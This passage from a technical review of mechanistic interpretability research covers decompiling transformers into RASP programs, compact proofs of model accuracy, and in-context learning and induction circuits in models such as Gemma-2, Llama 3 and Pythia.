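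Readable code can still contain errors that tests miss. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained such a model to state how often each symbol occurs in its input. It scored 100 per cent on random test sequences, but a solver searching for failures found that the program answered "six" for seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but seven was not among its possible answers because no training example had required it. Only one in 46,656 random sequences of seven symbols consists of a single repeated symbol, so a random test could easily miss the error.

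Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors. They added training examples with larger counts, and all five retrained models answered every input correctly.

Finding the cause of one error is much easier than understanding a whole program. Lee and colleagues could not recover the full algorithm from their frequency-ranking programs, which had 96 components and more than 2,000 lines. They did trace one mistake to a correct count that lowered the right answer's score by 8.6 and a wrong answer's by only 1.4.

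### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translate transformers trained in the usual way into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. D-RASP keeps the softmax, so a `select` produces numerical scores instead of true or false.

1. **Translate.** Every path through the model becomes a variable, and every interaction between two variables in a head's attention scores becomes a `select`. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation.
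2. **Prune.** The exact program is far too long, at about 16 million lines for one model with four layers of four heads. The researchers train a gate on each connection to remove as many as possible while keeping the output distribution close to the original. They begin with connections between whole components and then move on to single paths and single `select` operations.
3. **Simplify.** They replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward operations with standard ones from a library, such as "key equals query", wherever the predictions survive the change.

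One of the models they decompiled had two layers with one head each and copied a list of distinct numbers. Leaving out some special handling of markers, the recovered program is:

```
s1 = select(key=pos, query=pos, "key == query - 1")
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(key=a1, query=token, "key == query")
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
prediction = softmax(a2 + bias towards stopping)
```

This is an induction head. After the model outputs 23, for example, the program finds the position that follows 23 in the original list and copies the number there. When nothing matches strongly, the bias ends the output. The same five lines apply to lists of any length the model accepts, unlike a circuit drawn for one input template.

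Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Their method extracted programs for eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting upwards and finding the most frequent symbol. These were the same eight tasks on which at least one model generalised to the longer inputs. The method failed on parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. For 14 of 17 formal languages, at least one model generalised to longer inputs, and the method worked for nine of those 14. It succeeded for brackets nested up to two, four or twelve deep but failed for a depth of three, where the model depended on its layer normalisation.

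The researchers conclude that models that generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs. Part of the pattern may come from the test, because a program for a model that fails on long inputs must reproduce the model's mistakes. Six models were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest inputs. When the researchers required a match only up to 50 tokens, pruning worked for three of them. Some models can also be decompiled even though they don't generalise. In a separate run with ten random starting points, none of the models for an interleaved majority task generalised, but two could be decompiled.

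A decompiled program also need not match its model perfectly. Huang and colleagues count it as a success if it makes the same predictions as the model at every scored position on at least 90 per cent of random inputs. A theorem covers the first step for all inputs, but pruning gives up that guarantee. Only about a third of the `select` operations in the published programs matched a library entry, so people had to interpret the other matrices.

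### From an explanation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by using them to prove theorems. They trained 151 attention-only models, each with one layer and one head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

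Anyone can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, or a tighter lower bound on accuracy from a proof of the same length. Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with a general argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

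The first saving comes from splitting the model into its paths. Fix the last number, from which the head attends, and compare the correct answer with a wrong one. Let $w_j$ be the exponential of the attention score for number $j$, $u_j$ the advantage that copying it gives the correct answer, and $c$ the advantage from the last number's direct path to the output. Ignoring position, the correct answer wins if

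$$c+\frac{\sum_j w_j u_j}{\sum_j w_j}>0, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_j w_j(u_j+c)>0 .$$

Each number contributes its own term to the second sum. If we keep the maximum and the last number, and replace the rest with copies of whichever one of the rest has the lowest term, the sum cannot increase. So we only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each.

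Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, these proofs can cover all sufficiently small numbers together, using the worst case among them.

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
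| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group small numbers and simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |

The "cruder way" gives a loose bound because it minimises parts of a calculation separately. Suppose two parts contribute $-y$ and $y$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minima gives $-10$, because the first is smallest at $y = 10$ and the second at $y = 0$. Gross and colleagues doubled the bound by moving the predictable share of one part into the other before minimising.

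Small errors with no known pattern are harder to handle. Unlike an ablation, a proof must allow for the most damaging value each unexplained component could take. Removing the effect of position on attention left the models' accuracy almost unchanged, yet a proof must still allow for that effect. One pattern, about 620 times as large as the next, accounts for most of the attention scores. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the underlying matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound became useless. The actual errors mostly cancel, and nobody had a short explanation of why.

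Extensions have made progress on single components. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a feed-forward layer that helps to add numbers on a clock face. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues, in 2025, obtained a tighter bound from a more detailed explanation without lengthening the proof. It also outlines how to generate proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers using one shared set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ bounds the error of this description after layer $l$, then

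$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+t_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $t_l$ is the new error it adds. With $K_l=10$, an error of 0.01 could grow to 1 in two layers. The method gives useful bounds for single feed-forward layers but none so far for a whole model.

### What the two guarantee

A proof covers every input in its domain, but a bound on average accuracy doesn't identify the failures. The counting model that made 42 errors was right on 99.987 per cent of inputs, so a proof of 99.98 per cent accuracy would not have ruled out those errors. Running the model on every input gives the tightest bound but explains nothing about the mechanism. A short proof explains more because it has to establish facts about the weights, such as how attention rises with a number's size. Even so, a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

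A decompiled program gives more information about how the model works, but its agreement with the model is checked only on sampled inputs. Friedman and colleagues' programs match their models exactly, but the models must use a restricted architecture.

### What a lag-selecting model would need

That restriction would matter for lag selection. The heads in Friedman and colleagues' models either copy from one position or add whole numbers, so they can't directly produce fractional scores such as 0.889 and 0.111. Such a model would have to solve the task differently, so we would learn little about the three-layer circuit from its code.

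D-RASP is a better fit. For a model with one head in the first layer, three in the second, one in the third and no feed-forward layers, Huang and colleagues' formula gives a full translation of 372 lines. The hand-built circuit for three lags needs only 19 of those lines: three for the scores, nine for collecting them, five for choosing and copying a token, and two for the output. Pruning a trained model would show whether it needs the same lines. The test of success would have to be stricter than Huang and colleagues', which compares only the most likely next token. Under their test, a model that gives A a probability of 0.67 would count as matching one that gives it 0.9. A program for this task should match the whole distribution, including on sequences chosen to distinguish between rival explanations.

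The second layer is the main obstacle. D'Angelo and colleagues could not work out how models with fewer heads than lags store their overlapping scores. Decompilation would still produce a line of code for each relevant operation, but some lines might contain a 128-by-128 table with no recognisable pattern.

A proof might avoid this problem, but it can't check every input, because there are about $3\times10^{89}$ sequences of 128 tokens from an alphabet of five. The shortcut that works for finding the largest number also fails, because in a three-layer model a token's contribution depends on the other tokens. In the hand-built circuit, however, the second layer's attention depends only on position, so it is the same for every sequence. If that is nearly true of a trained model, a proof can use the model's actual attention weights without anyone interpreting them.

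The proof would still have to bound how much the tokens can change those weights and show that the correct lag usually gets the highest score. For a known transition matrix, researchers can calculate the expected scores directly, so they wouldn't need the general claim that D'Angelo and colleagues left unproved. Errors would remain a problem because the third layer magnifies them. With $\beta=100$, an error of 0.01 in the difference between two lags' average scores changes the odds between them by a factor of 2.7.

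The later models of D'Angelo and Flammarion would probably be an easier first target for both methods. They have only one head per layer, and their attention patterns closely match a known construction. Their training loss covers only the last prediction, so a theorem could be limited to that prediction.

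## Whether the same stages appear in large language models

Large language models learn from ordinary text and have feed-forward blocks as well as attention. To show that such a model works in the same stages as the lag-selection circuit, researchers would have to find components that extract evidence from single places in the context, components that combine the evidence, and components that use the total to produce the next token. They would also have to intervene on each component to check whether changing the evidence from one place shifts the total, and whether changing the total changes the next token in the predicted way.

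Finding the stages in the right order would prove little by itself, because any model that learns a rule from several examples has to read them before combining them, and combine them before applying the rule. A more informative analysis would show what each example contributes, whether the examples influence one another, and how the model weighs them.

### Learning from examples in Gemma-2 2B

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest case. It studied Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using prompts that had several solved examples and a query. One task was giving a country's capital, so after "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo", the query "Peru" calls for "Lima". The other tasks were capitalising a word, giving a verb's past tense, naming an athlete's sport and copying a word.

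They first looked for connections between positions in the prompt. They cut the connection from one position to another by replacing the keys and values that the second position reads from the first with those from a prompt of random words, in every layer and head at once. The simplest circuit they tried, which they call parallel, kept only the connections from each example's input to its output, from each output to the final separator (where the model answers), and from the query to that separator. This was nearly enough for some tasks but failed badly on two. Adding connections between examples, from input to input and from output to output, closed most of the gap.

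| Task, with ten examples | Full model | Parallel circuit | Selected circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Capital city | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% (parallel) |
| Capitalising | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

The selected circuits recover at least 90 per cent of the full model's accuracy, in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions too. But Bakalova and colleagues selected them by their accuracy with three and ten examples, so other prompt lengths are a fairer test. With five examples, the circuits for capital cities and past tenses recover only 78 and 81 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

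The researchers then used a gradient-based method to find the heads behind these connections. Heads that connect examples are mostly in the lower half of the network, while those that bring information to the final separator are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The second group includes most of the "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode the task. Earlier researchers had shown that inserting these outputs into a prompt without examples can make a model perform the task, which is good evidence that later components use them.

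### How Gemma's circuit differs from lag selection

In both circuits, separate positions hold local evidence and the final position gathers it. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or queries of the heads that gather this evidence with those from other valid prompts for the same task, accuracy changed by at most four points. These heads therefore don't favour examples that resemble the query, whereas an induction head would be expected to. The second layer of the lag-selection circuit similarly ignores which tokens are present and attends by position.

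The examples carry information about the task. Values from other valid examples worked just as well, but values from mismatched pairs such as "France London" destroyed performance on four of the five tasks. In the fifth, which paired athletes with sports, it was enough for the inputs to be athletes and the outputs to be sports.

The connections between examples have no counterpart in lag selection, where a token's scores depend only on that token and its candidate parents. They matter most when examples are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so this example fits both the past-tense task and copying. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model was right 95 per cent of the time, but the parallel circuit was right only 56 per cent of the time, mostly because it copied the query. A simple average of the evidence would have this weakness, since three decisive examples can't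 outweigh seven that suggest copying. Under Bayes' rule, one decisive example would rule out copying.

A larger circuit, with more connections between examples, reached 90 per cent accuracy. Within it, the researchers replaced the values passed from the decisive examples to the final position with values from prompts in which every example was decisive. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent, although the new values carried the right task. The values from the decisive examples apparently have to reflect the ambiguous examples around them in order to override those examples. Making the same replacement for the ambiguous examples did not reduce accuracy.

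Small models can also benefit from this extra step. Bakalova and colleagues trained transformers with 4 to 12 layers to infer a linear function from examples. The shallower models did clearly worse without connections between examples than unrestricted ones did.

The final stages differ more. A lag-selecting model copies a token from the context and looks up that token's row in a stored matrix, whereas "Lima" does not appear in Gemma's prompt. The researchers did not interpret the feed-forward blocks or individual heads, so their circuit does not show how the model gets from "Peru" and the task to the answer.

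### A small lag-selection task in Llama 3 70B

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a task much closer to lag selection. Each example has three items in the pattern ABA or ABB, so the third item repeats the first or the second. Predicting it amounts to choosing between lag 2 and lag 1, and copying the item instead of applying a transition matrix. Given two complete examples and the start of a third, Llama 3 70B was right 95 per cent of the time.

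They found three groups of heads:

- In early layers, heads at the third item of each example attend to the matching item and record whether it was an A or a B.
- In middle layers, heads at the final position attend to those third items and use the records to predict the role of the next item.
- In later layers, heads find the item with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

To identify the first two groups, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat", where the final "cat" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Swapping a head's output between the two changes the role without changing the word, and for these heads the swap moved the prediction towards the other rule's answer. For the third group, they kept the rule and swapped the items in the unfinished example. Because these interventions target individual heads, the match with score, gather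 and select is more specific than in Gemma. Both examples in a prompt always follow the same rule, so the experiment doesn't show how the middle heads combine conflicting evidence.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models the size of GPT-2 small on a similar task alone. The first group of heads appeared again, and patching confirmed its role, but the other two groups did not appear. Instead, the model seemed to store the two query items in separate parts of the residual stream and rotate them, depending on the rule, so that the correct one ended up in the part the output layer uses. The evidence for this rotation is observational. The middle stage may be missing because each prompt had only one complete example, so there was nothing to gather.

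The first stage depended on the training data. Li and Webb replaced the average internal signal for one role with that for the other and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. When models first reached 95 per cent accuracy, they switched 5 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and nearly always with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for the 100-token vocabulary to 95 per cent. A narrow task can therefore lead to a different mechanism even when accuracy is high. The test detects a representation of the role but can't show that attention heads produced it, because networks without attention also passed.

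### Heads that a search by attention pattern misses

In larger models, researchers often identify induction heads by where they attend in sequences of random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues did. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, applied such a test throughout the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The heads that passed the test when the circuit first formed and those that passed at the end of training overlapped by only about a third.

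Some heads that lost the induction pattern stopped contributing. In Pythia, three of them came to attend mainly to the first token, and removing them at the end of training did no harm. But one head in OLMoE, whose induction score fell from 156 to 1, came to attend from the current token to its previous occurrence. Removing it lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 3.1 percentage points. Another head had attended this way throughout training and never shown the induction pattern. Removing that head lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

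These losses are large relative to the baseline of only 4 to 5 per cent, but they are measured on few correct answers. Only OLMoE had heads that changed roles in this way and stayed necessary. If the result holds up, a search for the induction pattern misses part of the circuit. In the Q-composition version of the induction circuit, the first head attends to the previous occurrence and a later head uses that position. Xu's ablations don't test that connection, but path patching could.

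### How far n-gram rules go

An n-gram rule predicts the next token from how often each token followed a given short sequence in the training data. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used 378 rules, which differed in which of the last seven tokens they kept, dropped or treated as a wildcard. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The chosen rule and the model agreed on the most likely token up to 79 per cent of the time for a model trained on children's stories, and 68 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia.

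A single rule fixed in advance, which used the longest recent sequence found in the training data, matched the children's-story model's predictions only 57 per cent of the time. Much of the agreement between the rules and the model therefore depends on choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation. The rules also leave out anything the model learns from the context, and lag selection consists entirely of that kind of learning.

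Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared every model prediction with the same three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At a peak early in training, these explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in log-probabilities in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The share later fell most in the largest models, but never below half. The pattern also held for Mamba and RWKV, which have no standard attention layers, so a good match to n-grams is weak evidence about which circuit produces it.

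In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced every head's attention between two tokens with its average for that pair of tokens over a large body of text. Early in the training of three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, this barely changed the loss on common tokens. Around the time induction began, a gap opened between the loss with and without the replacement, and it kept growing. Until then, these models needed little more from attention than fixed tables of token pairs, much like the ones Elhage and colleagues read from one-layer models.

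### Feed-forward blocks, normalisation and many heads

In a transformer with feed-forward blocks, fixing the attention maps no longer makes the output an exact sum over paths. Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, works around this by replacing the blocks with an approximation built from more interpretable features. According to Barez and colleagues, it also holds attention and normalisation fixed for the prompt under study. The resulting graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the heads attended where they did. This is a serious omission for lag selection, because the selected lag is expressed in the third layer's attention.

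Normalisation makes each component's effect depend on all the others. Suppose one head writes 3 in one direction of the residual stream and another writes 4 in a perpendicular direction. The vector has length 5, and normalisation rescales it to length one, so the next layer reads 0.6 from the first head. If a third head adds 12 in a direction perpendicular to both, the length becomes 13 and the next layer reads only 0.23 from the first head, although that head's output hasn't changed.

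The number of paths also grows quickly. Two layers of 12 heads gave 169 paths, but Pythia 1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, which gives $9^{16}$, or about 1.9 quadrillion, even without counting the feed-forward blocks. In mixture-of-experts models, patching one layer can also change which feed-forward blocks later layers use, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched value from the effect of the new route.

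Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to scale to the most capable models. Training the replacement components for a 9-billion-parameter model can already take thousands of GPU-hours. Their figure of 60 to 80 per cent for a typical circuit applies to one behaviour at a time, so it does not mean researchers understand most of what a large model does.

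### Do mechanisms transfer from small models to large ones?

Small models have at least been a good source of hypotheses. Yang and colleagues took the idea for their middle stage from induction heads, then found heads in a 70-billion-parameter model that behave as predicted. Barez and colleagues think induction becomes more complicated with more layers and feed-forward blocks, but that earlier layers still pass on context that later ones use to retrieve a token. The Gemma results also held across model sizes that differ by more than a factor of ten.

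However, the tasks may have produced much of the agreement. The Gemma and Llama prompts lay out every example in the same format, and the researchers picked tasks that the models already did well. Ordinary text seldom separates its evidence so neatly. The tests of two-hop retrieval in language models didn't look for a circuit, and even where researchers do find one, other circuits may pass the same tests.

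The evidence that large language models share some kinds of computation with the three-layer model is stronger than the evidence that they divide it cleanly into layers. Llama has heads that score, gather and select, but each group is spread over a range of layers. In a three-layer model, a circuit with three dependent steps must use every layer. Researchers could test how much of the difference comes from depth by training 12-layer models with feed-forward blocks on lag selection alone, then patching the scores and totals at each layer. If the stages spread out there too, training on ordinary text can't be the reason. For Llama, a prompt with two ABA examples and one ABB example would show whether the middle heads average conflicting evidence, as the lag-selection circuit does.
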